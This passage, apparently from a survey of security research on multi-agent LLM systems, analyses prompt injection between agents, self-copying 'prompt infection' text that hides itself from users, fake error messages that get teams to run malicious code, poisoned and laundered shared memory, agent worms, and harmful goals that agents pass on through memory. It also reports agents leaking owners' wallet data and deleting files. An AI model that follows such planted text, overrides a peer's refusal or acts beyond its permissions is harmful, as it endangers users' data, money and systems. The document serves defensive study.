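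Changes to the list of models explain little of this. Sixteen models appear in both versions, and at least eight of them must have switched from resisting the user to complying. The counting rule probably explains more. The earlier version describes a single malicious command that reached each model by different routes. In the latest version, Lupinacci and colleagues combined three forms of the command with two persuasive messages and tested each model on the six prompts. They counted a model as vulnerable if at least one prompt succeeded. If each prompt had a 30% chance of working on a given model, independently of the others, 1 − 0.7⁶ = 88% of models would count as vulnerable.

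The user condition also seems to have become easier for the attacker. The earlier version describes asking the agent to check whether the text was malicious and run the command only if it was safe. In the latest version, the user just sends the malicious prompt.

Counting every prompt separately, as in the last column of the table, gives a fairer comparison. The peer's advantage over the user is then only seven percentage points, and it depends on which of the two messages was used. The message that stressed urgency worked for 61% of prompts from the user and 91% through a peer. The message that made running the command a condition for answering worked for 87% from the user and only 72% through a peer. Some failures in the peer condition may have occurred because the agent that read the document never passed the command on.

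The peer route made the biggest difference with models that were cautious towards users. Claude 4 Opus ran the command for two of the six prompts when they came from a user, one when they came from a document, and five when they came through a peer. Llama 4 ran it for none from a user and four through a peer. GPT-4o mini ran it for all six whatever the source, so the experiment couldn't show whether that model trusted peers more.

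Lupinacci and colleagues argue that mutual trust is "the sole relevant factor" because they built the agents the same way in each condition, but the wording around the command and the agents' standing instructions also differed. The user's request and the document both surround the command with pressure to run it. In the example that the paper prints, the first agent passes only the command to its peer. Such pressure is a common sign of an attack, so the peer may comply because that sign is missing, regardless of who sent the command. Unlike in the other conditions, the peer's standing instructions also state that other agents call on it to carry out specific operations, which comes close to telling it to do what they ask.

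Measuring trust as defined earlier would also require sending the bare command from a user. If it worked 81% of the time from either source, trust in peers would be zero, but the published figures would be the same. Compliance also may not mean that a model believes the request is harmless. In the user condition, five models identified the command as malicious and ran it anyway.

A further experiment with three of the models is also evidence against explaining the results by trust alone. Lupinacci and colleagues replaced the general command tool with one that only tests whether another computer responds. The attack still worked on all three models when it came from the user or a document, because the text attached a second command to the computer's address. It failed every time it came through a peer, because the peer picked out the address and ignored the rest. When the researchers switched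 to a tool that had an option for running other programs, the attack worked through a peer again on all three models. The second agent's tool therefore mattered at least as much as the source of the request.

### Text that copies itself

Lupinacci and colleagues studied a single hop from one agent to another. In a longer chain, a hostile instruction has to survive each agent's rewriting, and an agent that summarizes a document will usually leave out most of it. Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, dealt with this by making the text include an order to copy it. The attack then proceeds as follows:

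1. The first agent reads an outside document that contains the text, and drops its original task.
2. It carries out whichever part of the attack fits its role. An agent with access to a database, for instance, adds records to a data field that travels with the text.
3. It sends the next agent the entire text, including the order to copy it.
4. Each later agent does the same. The last one delivers the result, such as a malicious link for the user, and leaves out the copy so that the user sees nothing odd.

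Lee and Tiwari tested a chain of agents in which the first read emails, PDFs or web pages, and later ones worked as strategist, summarizer, editor and writer. All agents in a chain ran on the same model, either GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers paired 120 user requests with three kinds of attack (scams, manipulated content and malicious links), for 360 combinations. An attack succeeded if the final agent produced the harmful output and concealed the text that caused it. They also tested data theft, which required at least three compromised agents: one to read the document, one to fetch the records, and one to write code that would send them out. For comparison, they wrote a simpler attack that told the first agent to pass a single order to the second, with no order to copy anything.

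When every agent could read the full history of messages, copying raised the success rate by about 14% with GPT-4o and roughly tripled it with GPT-3.5. But for data theft with more than three agents, the simpler attack without copying did about 8% better on average, probably because agents had trouble reproducing a long text accurately while also stealing data.

When each agent read only part of its predecessors' history, the self-copying attack succeeded about 20% less often, and the simpler one rarely got past the second agent. Copying therefore made the most difference when agents saw only part of the history. The self-copying attack succeeded less often in this setting because it depended on each agent copying the text to the next. If each of five agents does so with probability 0.9, the whole chain works in 0.9⁵ = 59% of cases. If all five can read the full history, a failure in the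 middle matters less, because later agents can still find the text in an earlier message.

GPT-3.5 resisted the attack more often than GPT-4o, but largely through incompetence. When an attack on GPT-4o failed, it was usually because the model ignored it (66% of failures with the self-copying version). GPT-3.5 ignored the attack in only 9% of failures, and many of the others involved errors or no action at all. Lee and Tiwari describe GPT-4o as better at recognizing attacks and more dangerous once compromised. The claim about danger is better supported, because an attack that needs several agents to follow a complicated procedure clearly works better with more capable agents. The 66% appears to be a share of failed attacks, so it doesn't measure how often GPT-4o resists them overall.

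Lee and Tiwari also tried the attack outside a fixed chain, in a simulated town of 10 to 50 agents that ran on GPT-4o and talked in random pairs. The researchers compromised one agent at the start by overriding its standing instructions. All 10 agents in the smallest town were infected after an average of 4.7 turns, and all 50 in the largest after about 10.7. A population five times as large thus took a little over twice as long, which is what exponential growth, as in *Agent Smith*, would predict. Lee and Tiwari instead see this as a sign that the infection spreads more efficiently in larger populations. The spread also depended on a trick that made each agent's memory system rate the hostile text as highly important. Without it, the infection died out after about three turns.

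The town is weaker evidence about real systems than the chain, because its agents had no task competing with the hostile text. The models used in both settings are now several generations old, and Lee and Tiwari mention only preliminary tests on Claude, which showed similar weaknesses.

### Labelling messages from peers

Lee and Tiwari propose a simple defence called LLM tagging. Software puts the sending agent's name in front of each message so that the next agent can tell a peer's output from the user's request.

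Tagging alone lowered the attack success rate by only 5%, but it worked much better in combination with other measures. One of these, marking, inserts a special symbol into text to separate agents' messages from the user's. Marking alone blocked every attack until Lee and Tiwari adapted the attack by putting other symbols between its words, after which 76% of attacks succeeded. Marking and tagging together reduced the success rate to zero. Tagging combined with an instruction never to modify the user's instructions reduced it to 3%. Repeating the user's instructions around each agent's message did almost nothing by itself, but combined with tagging it reduced the rate to 16%.

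A plausible reason for these results is that naming the sender and telling the agent to protect the user's instructions each supply something the other lacks. If a message is only labeled "Researcher:", the agent can see where it came from but not what to do about it. An agent that treats colleagues as legitimate sources of work could even take the name as a reason to comply. A rule about protecting the user's instructions is hard to follow if the agent can't tell which instructions came from the user.

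The zero may overstate how well the combination works. Marking alone also scored zero until the researchers adapted their attack to it, and they describe no comparable effort to break the combination. They wrote all the attacks by hand and acknowledge that automatically generated ones might succeed. The tag is also ordinary text, and Ye and colleagues found that a message's style can outweigh such markers. In the running example, the tag on the researcher's message would be accurate even though the account number in it was false.

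### False reports to an orchestrator

An orchestrator has to act on what its agents report. If the research agent reports that it can't open an invoice, a good orchestrator looks for another way. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) presents an attack that exploits this flexibility. The paper distinguishes data, the content that agents produce, from metadata, such as error messages and progress reports, which determines what happens next.

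The attack starts with a web page or file that looks like an error message. It says that the reader lacks permission to see the content and that running a certain file would fix the problem. The agent that reads it reports the apparent error to the orchestrator. To finish the user's task, the orchestrator asks the agent that can run code to run that file. The attacker never contacts the orchestrator or the code-running agent, and a legitimate agent delivers the false report. This is the confused deputy problem from the running example, except that the target is a computer instead of a bank account.

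Triedman and colleagues tested three open-source frameworks for building agent teams, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, mostly in their default settings. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, though CrewAI worked only with the two OpenAI models. A typical AutoGen team had an orchestrator, a file reader, a web reader, a programmer and a code executor. The researchers ran each combination of two user-request wordings and three error-message styles 10 times, for a total of 60 runs per model and orchestrator. They counted an attack as successful if the team reached the point of executing the attacker's program, which they intercepted.

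They report average success rates of 45% to 64% for their main web attack. For AutoGen, however, these averages match the per-model results for local files, and the averages they give for local files match the web results. The two sets seem to have changed places. Averaging the per-model results again gives:

| Arrangement | Local file | Web page |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, orchestrator with a written task ledger | 58% | 67% |
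| AutoGen, orchestrator without a ledger | 64% | 70% |
| AutoGen, agents take turns in a fixed order | 58% | 77% |
| CrewAI, default orchestrator | 58% | 53% |
| MetaGPT, Data Interpreter | 2% | 49% |

Success rates varied widely between models. In MetaGPT, the web attack succeeded in 90% of runs with GPT-4o and 2% with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Some teams were nearly as good at carrying out the attack as they were at ordinary work. The attack also succeeded in roughly 27% to 36% of AutoGen runs when the web page was only a screenshot of the attack, with no machine-readable text. A filter that reads only a page's text would have missed those cases.

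When a user directly asked teams running on GPT-4o to execute malicious code, they never did it, and they explicitly refused 72% of the time. In the web attack, teams running on the same model executed malicious code in 58% to 90% of runs, depending on the framework. As in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, though, the two requests were very different, since the user named the harmful action while the attack presented it as a routine fix for an error. The comparison therefore doesn't measure trust in peers, but it does show that a model's refusals of direct requests are a poor guide to how a team built on it will behave.

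Triedman and colleagues' attack uses an error message to get an agent to run a stranger's program. This is a prompt injection under the definition used here, because the message comes from a sender with no authority to instruct the agent. Triedman and colleagues instead call it a new type of attack, partly because three injection templates from earlier research almost never worked (0% to 1%). Their own method succeeded, but it was designed for these teams of agents, and the comparison doesn't show how well other injections would have worked with the same amount of tailoring.

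The attack also probably does not always work by misleading an orchestrator about which agent to choose. It succeeded about as often in the fixed-order arrangement, where no orchestrator chooses who acts next and the code-running agent gets its turn anyway. All the agents could see part of the others' history, so the false report may have persuaded the code-running agent directly.

In some transcripts, one agent's refusal or suspicion had no effect on the rest of the team, a problem that the success rates don't capture. In one AutoGen run, the programmer refused to write malicious code, so the file reader wrote some, with a comment warning against running it, and another agent ran it. In several CrewAI runs, the programmer recognized the code as malicious and wrote a warning next to it, but then reported success to the orchestrator, which told it to run the code. An orchestrator whose job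 is to work around obstacles may treat a refusal as another one, unless software makes the refusal final.

Stronger models again helped the attacker. Triedman and colleagues combined GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in different roles in CrewAI and tried two attacks, one that took over the computer and another that stole personal data. The average success rate was 47% with GPT-4o as orchestrator and 28% with GPT-4o mini. The stronger model was presumably better at getting a team through several steps, which is also why developers choose it as an orchestrator.

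### Messages altered in transit

An attacker can influence a team of agents by altering their messages, without controlling an agent or planting a poisoned document. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied an attacker who can read and change the messages going to one agent, which could happen if agents run on different servers and communicate over an insecure network. The attacker doesn't know how the team is organized. Each time a message comes in, a separate language model judges how well its last attempt worked and writes a new instruction for the victim. The victim's replies then spread the influence to its peers.

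He and colleagues built teams of GPT-4o agents in two frameworks, AutoGen and Camel, and arranged them in four ways. In a chain, each agent writes only to the next. In a tree, agents discuss a problem in small groups and send summaries upward. In a complete network, all agents read each other, and in a random network, each reads some of the others. The teams answered biology and physics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and solved programming problems from two collections, one of 164 tasks and one of 974. The attacker tried to make the team do one of three things: answer with a letter four places after the right one (F instead of B), add an unwanted function that scans the names of the user's files, or refuse to help.

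The table averages their published results over the two frameworks and the relevant sets of tasks:

| Attacker's aim | Chain | Tree | Complete | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong letter in a quiz | 85% | 47% | 59% | 51% |
| Unwanted function in a program | 97% | 92% | 95% | 77% |
| Refusal to help | 92% | 83% | 90% | 78% |

The unwanted function was an easy target because the program still did what the user had asked, which gave the other agents little reason to object. The quiz attack required a more visible change, because MMLU questions offer only the options A to D and the attacker wanted the team to choose an option that didn't exist. Remarkably, this worked about half the time even in the tree, where the attacker couldn't reach several of the agents directly. But an agent that writes F when the answer is B may be following an odd formatting rule while still believing that B is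 correct. The result is therefore little evidence of how easily a peer could plant a believable false fact.

The study has no comparable attack as a baseline and doesn't separate the malicious message's effect on the victim from the victim's effect on its peers. A 47% success rate could mean that the victim nearly always complied and its peers often resisted, or the other way round. These are different problems for defenders. Digital signatures would expose a message altered in transit, but a message signed by an agent that has already been persuaded would pass the check.

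### Which patterns of connection limit the damage

These experiments appear to conflict on how agents should be connected. Lee and Tiwari's attack did worse when agents saw less of each other's history, which suggests that cutting connections helps. In He and colleagues' quiz, however, agents in the complete network resisted the wrong letter better than agents in the chain, where each read only its predecessor. In AutoGen, the success of Triedman and colleagues' attack varied by only 6 to 10 percentage points between arrangements, far less than it varied between models.

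Much of the conflict disappears once we ask what the attacker needs. If one particular agent has to act on the hostile text, every additional path to that agent helps the attacker. In the running example, suppose that a false note passes from the researcher to the planner with probability 0.6, and from the planner to the payments agent with the same probability. It then gets through in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of cases. If the payments agent can also read the researcher's note directly, again with a 0.6 chance of accepting it, and the two paths are independent, the probability rises to

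1 − (1 − 0.36)(1 − 0.6) = 74%

The extra connection more than doubles the risk. This is the situation in *Prompt Infection*, where a full history gives the text more than one route to the agents it must reach.

When the team produces a joint answer, additional paths can also carry corrections. In He and colleagues' chain of three agents, the victim sat in the middle, and the last agent, which submitted the answer, received messages only from the victim. In the complete network, a separate judge read the whole discussion, including messages from agents that had solved the question for themselves. On quiz questions, those agents often knew enough to contradict the victim. With the unwanted function, they had no reason to object, and the attack succeeded almost as often in the complete network as in the chain (95% against 97%).

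He and colleagues' ranking of the four structures is weak evidence about structure itself, because other things varied too. The chain and the complete network had three agents each, the random network had four, and the tree had six (two parents with two children each). The attacker therefore controlled the messages to a third of the agents in the chain and the complete network, but to only a sixth in the tree. The tree may have done well on the quiz partly because it was larger. The victim's position and the way the team reached its final answer also changed. A cleaner test would keep the number of agents and the decision rule fixed and try the victim in different positions.

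Abedini and colleagues came closer to this in the discussions described earlier. A star network was safer than a full network when the attacker was at the edge of the star, but more dangerous when the attacker was at the centre. The orchestrator in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* was at the centre of such a star and passed on what an agent at the edge had told it. Connecting the researcher only to the planner therefore gives little protection if the planner repeats everything the researcher reports.

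Other researchers have planted false claims or faulty work, rather than instructions, in teams of agents. Lee and Tiwari cite Ju and colleagues, and Huang and colleagues, for evidence that false information and errors can harm a team's performance. A paper by He and colleagues cites Amayuelas and colleagues for evidence that agents can persuade others to abandon their tasks. These attacks are more like the false account number than like self-copying text, since they don't need any agent to follow an order. Limiting how much history agents share would do less to stop them, because a short false claim survives summarizing much better than a long instruction.

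For the company in the example, the results support connecting the payments agent to the supplier register but not to the researcher's notes. Reading the notes would give the false number another path to the payments agent and bring no independent information. The register would add a path that the researcher can't influence. Both changes concern a single agent, and a diagram that labelled the team a chain, a star or a full network wouldn't show them.

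All four experiments used models that their developers have since replaced, so the exact percentages won't hold for current systems. Evidence from newer models comes mostly from studies with other designs. *AgentWorm* and *Share-Borne AI Virus* found that newer models still pass on hostile text, and Abedini and colleagues found that they still give in to persistent peers. But the rate at which models pass on hostile text isn't enough to tell whether they trust peers in particular or are credulous in general.

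## Laboratory experiments on shared memory and scratchpads

Unlike a direct message, a stored note remains after the conversation ends, reaches agents its writer never addressed, and may appear without its writer's name. Persistence also gives a false entry more chances to do harm. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of retrieving the entry and acting on it in any given task. If the tasks are independent, the chance that this happens at least once in 20 tasks is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. An experiment that tests only one later task would measure the 5% chance and miss the cumulative risk.

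Developers accept this risk because memory is very useful. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test on tasks that built on earlier sessions. Agents with an active memory completed over 80% of the tasks, compared with roughly 45% for agents that relied on a long context alone.

Hua and colleagues describe shared memory as indirect communication, and agents can communicate this way without knowing it. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) gave agents tasks that depended on each other, never told them that other agents existed, and described the shared memory as a convenience for their own use. Agents still read their partner's intermediate results from it, and they succeeded jointly only by using it.

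How often this could happen depended on the model, because some agents never wrote anything down. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 nano always stored an intermediate result, Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 9 of 50 trials, and Gemini 3.7 Flash did so in none of 100. An agent that assumes a shared store is its own notebook could presumably also mistake a peer's false note for its own earlier finding.

Stored text can have a large and specific effect on what an agent does later. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), agents spent 30 hours in a simulated world and kept notes on what they learned. One found that it could make extra building blocks by throwing a rock hard enough. When the researchers erased every mention of this technique from its memory files, the average number of towers it built fell from six to two, while its scores on three other goals stayed the same.

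### Writing and summarising

For a stored note to affect a peer, an agent has to write it, the note usually has to survive being summarized, and the peer has to retrieve it and act on it.

False facts easily enter memory when a system stores everything. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) ran such a system for 100 turns on a benchmark of true and false facts. Half of the memory stayed wrong throughout. The wrong facts crowded out right ones in the agent's memory searches, and the quality of its answers levelled off at 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a consistency check before each write, the wrong share fell below 3% by turn 90 and quality rose to 0.88. However, the benchmark was artificial, and this kind of check will probably work less well against deliberate lies, since an agent can repeat a false account number consistently.

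Summaries usually come next, because raw notes are long and contexts are limited. Two perfectly reasonable summaries can be enough to remove a note's source, as in this imaginary case:

- The researcher writes in the notes file: "An email from an address we haven't dealt with before says that Harlow Paper has moved to a new bank, account ending 4471. I have not confirmed this with the supplier."
- At the end of the day, software condenses the file for shared memory: "The researcher reports that Harlow Paper has a new account ending 4471 (unconfirmed)."
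- At the end of the month, it merges everything about the supplier into one entry: "Harlow Paper: office supplies, invoices due in 30 days, account ending 4471."

The summaries added no information, but the daily one left out the unfamiliar address, and the monthly one left out any mention of the researcher or the doubt. A payments agent that would have questioned the original note has little reason to question the final entry, which looks like a company record. The final entry may also be easier to find, because it matches a search for Harlow Paper's account details better than the original note, which is mostly about an email.

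A compromised researcher could leave out the caveat, but the example shows that even an honest researcher's caveat may not help.

The problem gets worse if the writer quotes the number in a report and the system stores the report too. Memory then holds two entries that agree, although both come from one email. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes work by Yedidel Louck on such manufactured corroboration. Louck also studied how summaries and repetition by trusted tools can give a claim authority that its source never had.

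A summary can also keep a message's effect while removing the words a filter would detect. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) simulated matched pairs of online discussions that differed only in whether the first agent to reply was told to be hostile or constructive. Later agents had neutral instructions, and in one arrangement they read a running summary and the message they were answering. After a hostile start, the summary might contain only a remark that the discussion had become heated, which an automatic toxicity detector rated as harmless. The agents that read it still wrote more hostile replies than their counterparts in the constructive version.

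Wang and colleagues call this memory laundering. Removing hostile text before the system summarised it substantially reduced the effect. Cleaning the finished summary could leave the effect in place, because the detector flagged little of it. One weakness of the design is that agents also saw the message they were answering, so some of the hostility may have come from that message. Hostile tone also differs from a false fact like the false account number, which looks harmless in every version and so doesn't need laundering.

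### How attacks fade as agents reword them

Men, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *A Troublemaker with Contagious Jailbreak Makes Chaos in Honest Towns*, measured how an attack weakens as it passes from one agent's memory to another's. Most of their simulated towns had 20 agents, each with its own memory, running on Llama 3 8B, a small open model. In each exchange, one agent asked a question, such as which food truck was famous for its tacos. Its partner looked up the most relevant item in memory and answered in the voice of an assigned personality, and the first agent stored the answer. One agent, the attacker, started with false answers. Over 150 rounds, the researchers gave all the agents multiple-choice questions and counted how often they chose the attacker's answer.

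In the ordinary attack, each false answer came with an extra string of text that made memory searches more likely to return it. Other agents lost the string when they paraphrased the answer, and by the third step the answer was harder to retrieve than irrelevant material. The false claim's power to mislead agents that did read it lasted longer. It also declined, but after six steps it was still above the level that Men and colleagues counted as harmless.

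They then wrote a version that also made agents copy the text, much like the self-copying attack that Lee and Tiwari tested on chains of agents. The table gives the share of answers that matched the attacker's, averaged over towns where few, half or nearly all of the agents knew the right answers:

| Who can talk to whom | No attacker | Ordinary attack | Self-copying attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone to everyone | 16.8% | 69.5% | 90.5% |
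| Neighbours in a line | 13.3% | 20.7% | 44.2% |
| Neighbours in a star | 14.4% | 20.0% | 38.9% |

The 20% for ordinary attacks in lines and stars overstates their effect, because agents that didn't know an answer had to guess, and some chose the attacker's option even when there was no attacker. The ordinary attack added only about seven percentage points in the line and six in the star. All of these figures are for the round with the highest share. The star was also unusual because whole lines of agents were attached to its centre, so its outermost agents could be several hops away.

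The size of the town also mattered. When all agents could talk to each other, the ordinary attack reached 97% in a town of 6 agents but only 32% in a town of 100, while the self-copying attack reached 85% in the larger town. This fits the epidemic models. An attack that fades after a hop or two depends mostly on the attacker meeting its victims directly, whereas a self-copying attack gains another spreader with each agent it affects.

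Men and colleagues define shared memory in an appendix, but every agent they tested had its own memory. Their experiments therefore don't show that shared memory spreads attacks more readily than separate memories do, although *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, cites their work for that claim.

Their results do suggest why the claim might be true. If all agents read the same store, they all see the attacker's original wording, so the attack doesn't have to survive being reworded as it passes from agent to agent. But a shared store also puts honest agents' correct entries next to the false one, and a search may return those instead. To settle the question, researchers would have to test both arrangements with the same agents and the same attack.

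Fading also does little to protect the company in the running example. The false account number doesn't depend on a special string that could be lost, and agents have good reason to copy the digits exactly.

### Whether a small amount of contamination is safe

Citing Liu's *Memory Contagion* (2026), *Always-On Agents* also reports that biased entries in shared memory have no safe level. Liu studied a mild bias, a preference for long answers. An agent answered each question four times, and an evaluator that favoured length picked the answer to store. A later agent retrieved stored answers before answering new questions. Liu measured the distance between this agent's behaviour and its behaviour when a neutral evaluator had picked the stored answers. A distance of zero means the behaviour was identical.

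The distance was 13.18 with the biased answers stored in full. When a language model summarised them first, it fell by 84%, to 2.03, probably because summarising shortens long answers. Shortening had the opposite effect on the caveat about Harlow Paper, where it removed a safeguard. In a separate test, Liu mixed biased and neutral answers, and the distance rose steadily from 1.2 when 20% of the entries were biased to 9.7 when all of them were.

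Liu reports "no observed safe threshold" based on the result at 20%, the smallest share tested, so 5% or 1% might be harmless. Even at 20%, the effect is uncertain. The distance can't be negative, so chance differences alone would produce a positive number, and Liu gives no margin of error for the 1.2. The scale is also puzzling, since the paper defines the distance in terms of scores between 0 and 1, which could never be 13 apart. The answers stored in memory were only slightly biased, averaging 298 words instead of 290.

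The effect also appeared in only one model, an older version of DeepSeek. A newer DeepSeek model and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both showed a distance of exactly zero with a fully biased memory. This is weak evidence that either model is immune, because the test had six questions and Liu ran it only once with Claude. Liu also tested a preference for answers that cite authorities, and it did not carry over in any of 15 controlled runs. The paper's abstract still gives a large effect for that preference, based on a single earlier run that Liu could not replicate.

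Even a small amount of bad memory is a concern because agents search for entries that match a query, and an attacker can write an entry to match. If a search instead returned five entries at random from a memory that was 1% bad, at least one bad entry would appear in 1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9% of searches. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* lists an attack called AgentPoison that succeeded at least 80% of the time with less than 0.1% of the memory poisoned. It also lists InjecMEM, which succeeded in 76.6% of cases when the agent retrieved the bad entry and 35.6% overall. These rates imply that the agent retrieved the entry a little under half the time.

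The share of bad entries is a poor measure of risk. One wrong account number for a supplier, among ten thousand entries, is enough to cause harm if a search for that supplier returns it.

### Files that agents load automatically

Many agents load certain files without a search, either at the start of every session or on a schedule. These files can include basic instructions, long-term notes and lists of pending tasks. Anyone who can get text into such a file can be fairly sure that the agent will read it.

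Zha and Wang (2026) tested three open-source agent frameworks in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, leaving them unnamed while the maintainers work on fixes. They used a program to trace how stored text reaches the model, and found 31 files or similar stores that an agent could write to and would later load into its context. In the tests, one hostile message led an agent to save hostile content. A scheduled task later loaded it, and the agent passed it on through a shared channel, where another agent picked it up. These chains ran for three hops in each framework, and also across frameworks, with no human action after the first message.

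Of the 31 stores, 26 fed into the user's turn and 5 into the system prompt. Hostile text seemed to have more effect in the user's turn, where Zha and Wang report "High" compliance, than in the system prompt, where they report "Lower" compliance. This is surprising, because developers train models to prioritize system messages over users' messages. Zha and Wang's explanation is that models treat the user's turn as work to do and the system prompt as background, and that text just before the model's answer has more influence.

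That explanation may be right, but the paper gives no figures, and the type of file varied along with its position. Task lists went into the user's turn, while identity and policy files went into the system prompt. An agent may therefore follow a hostile line in a task list because of the type of file rather than its position. Loading the same file in both positions would separate the two explanations.

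Zha and Wang also argue that reading can be riskier than writing. Security engineers usually treat writing as the main threat to a system's integrity and reading as a threat to its secrets. But when an agent reads hostile text, the text can change what the agent does with permissions it already has. Disabling file writing in one framework stopped the attack from persisting, but it still spread through messages. When the researchers disabled messaging instead, the attack persisted but didn't spread.

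The argument has limits, since blocking the original write would also have stopped the stored attack. But it is a reason to check which agents read a file as well as which agents write to it. The false number does no damage until it reaches the payments agent, which can move money.

Their defence, RTW-A, therefore tries to break up a sequence in which an agent stores untrusted text, an agent later reads it, and the reader then does something risky. It has four parts:

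- Software tracks which files contain outside text or the output of an agent that has read such text. An agent can't load these files while it has risky permissions, though an ordinary program can still process them and return a limited result, such as a pass or fail.
- Files with core instructions can't change while the system is running.
- New memories go into a waiting area, and only entries with an approved format, source and scope move to the memory that agents load automatically.
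- An agent that has to read outside material, such as an email or a peer's message, loses its risky permissions afterwards or needs approval to use them.

Zha and Wang prove that hostile text can't complete the sequence if the software controls every relevant read and action, its labels survive from one session to the next, the system starts from clean files, and only something outside the model can remove a label. They tested the defence in one of the three frameworks, where it stopped all of their attacks. They say ordinary work continued, but they have not yet published their figures on how much the defence slows agents down.

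This rule could restrict agents considerably. In the running example, the researcher reads the web all day, so every line it writes in the notes file would count as untrusted, and the payments agent would lose its access to the bank if it read that file. The rule is probably a good one for a company that pays a few dozen suppliers, but it could stop much of the work of a team of programming agents that constantly build on each other's files.

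### Goals that one agent leaves for another

Stored text can contain a harmful goal even if no outsider wrote it. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an agent with a harmful goal it cannot yet carry out would leave that goal in memory for a later agent with different permissions.

In one of 20 scenarios, the first agent's instructions lead it to regard a team's wiki folder as a security risk that someone should delete. The folder isn't available in that session, and the agent has no permission to delete anything, so it leaves a note in memory. A later agent with ordinary instructions, an unrelated task, and permission to delete files loads the note, finds the folder, and destroys the only copy of the team's manuals. The harmful tools were simulated, and a run counted as a success only if the first agent stored the goal and the later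 one acted on it.

Across 11 models, a later agent took the harmful action in 58% of runs when the first agent's instructions named the harmful goal. When the instructions described only the first agent's beliefs and values, this happened in 18% of runs, and every model did it in at least one scenario. Goals could survive 100 sessions of unrelated work, and weaker models could pass them to more capable ones. When the researchers removed the harmful goal from the first agent's instructions, the later agent no longer took the harmful action.

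Removing the memory tool reduced the spread but did not end it. In 74% of sessions, agents wrote the goal to an ordinary file instead, and a later agent carried it out in 11% of runs. With memory available, the success rate for the same combinations of scenario and model was 71%. The rate probably dropped because the software loads memory into every session, while a later agent sees a file only if it opens it. Having another model audit new memories also reduced the spread without ending it.

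The 58% figure is weak evidence of what models would do unprompted. In an example that Das and colleagues print, the instructions describe the harmful trick and tell the agent to record it for future sessions. The 18% figure is more informative, but the corresponding example still describes an agent that keeps working notes because similar environments recur, which comes close to suggesting that it write the trick down. Das and colleagues acknowledge that current models don't generally pursue such goals, which is why they had to induce them.

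The later agent's behaviour is more worrying, because that agent had no harmful instructions and still acted on the note. It may have mistaken the note for its own earlier judgement rather than trusted a peer, since the software presented the note as part of the agent's own memory.

### Clean-up, ordinary traffic and human readers

These set-ups leave out much of what would happen to stored notes in a working company, such as routine clean-up. With the 5% chance per task assumed earlier, an entry that expired after 5 tasks would do harm in 23% of cases, compared with 64% for one that lasted for 20. Some systems also recheck an entry before it moves from private to shared memory, as the defence MAPLE-Guard does.

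Deleting an entry that has spread is harder. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* notes that copies may remain in conversation logs, summaries, search indexes and other shared stores. If the company deleted the researcher's original note about Harlow Paper, the monthly supplier entry would still contain the account number.

A system can instead delete everything that depends on the bad note, but it may then lose much good material. The survey describes one such system, LinEra, in a test that removed 1% of the turns in a set of conversations. When each summary covered a whole session, this erased 73% of the stored summaries and other derived memories, and a score for answering questions fell from 27.8 to 13.8. When each summary covered only four turns, it erased 3.8% and the score fell from 31.8 to 30.7. Summarizing fewer turns at a time therefore greatly reduced the loss,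 but it also leaves more entries to store and search.

The survey mentions a benchmark, MemoryDojo, in which adding harmless interactions changed how often poisoned memories affected later tasks. An experiment that plants a note in a nearly empty memory may therefore produce a different result from one that plants it among many ordinary records.

The experiments also leave out people who read the agents' notes. An accountant who has dealt with Harlow Paper for years might notice the new account number and call the supplier. But a colleague in a hurry might trust a tidy entry in the company's own records and copy the number into the supplier register. The check before payment would then approve the new number.

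## Attack tests on live networks of agents

Agents in a live network have weeks of conversations in memory, a reputation among their peers, and an owner whose data and money they handle, none of which agents had in most laboratory experiments. An attacker can exploit all three. These differences also make test results harder to interpret, because testers can't rerun the same history with one detail changed.

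### Two networks

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on an internal, sandboxed platform where over 100 agents acted for human owners. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-class models. A timer woke each agent every few minutes, so it could act without being asked. The agents posted and voted in a public forum, sent direct messages, scheduled meetings, and exchanged money and goods. As basic safeguards, the platform limited tool use, made agents wait 30 minutes between posts, and blocked certain tools for agents with low scores from their peers' votes.

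In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller test with six agents. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and shared a server on the chat service Discord. The other two ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and shared another. Each agent had its own virtual computer, lasting memory and permission to run commands, and could rewrite its own instruction files. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave, mostly while posing as strangers or as an agent's owner.

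Neither team measured how often attacks work. Shapira and colleagues rightly argue that a single counterexample is enough to demonstrate a vulnerability, but they mention that several researchers failed to impersonate an agent's owner before one succeeded, and they didn't document every failure. Microsoft Research reports no success rates and no comparison in which the same request came from someone other than a peer. These tests therefore show what can happen in a network of agents, but they don't measure inter-agent trust as defined earlier.

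### Obeying a peer

In Microsoft's first attack, a tester sent one agent a message that looked like a relay game. It told the agent to look up its owner's private wallet data, send the data back, choose another agent from the directory and forward the instructions. All six agents in the test group did this. After six hops the message returned to the first agent, and it kept circulating for over twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. By then the agents had made more than 100 model calls, which the platform billed to their owners.

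The agents failed by treating a peer's request as a reason to act, although no peer had any right to the wallet data. Checking the sender's identity wouldn't have helped, because after the first hop each message came from a genuine agent with a genuine owner.

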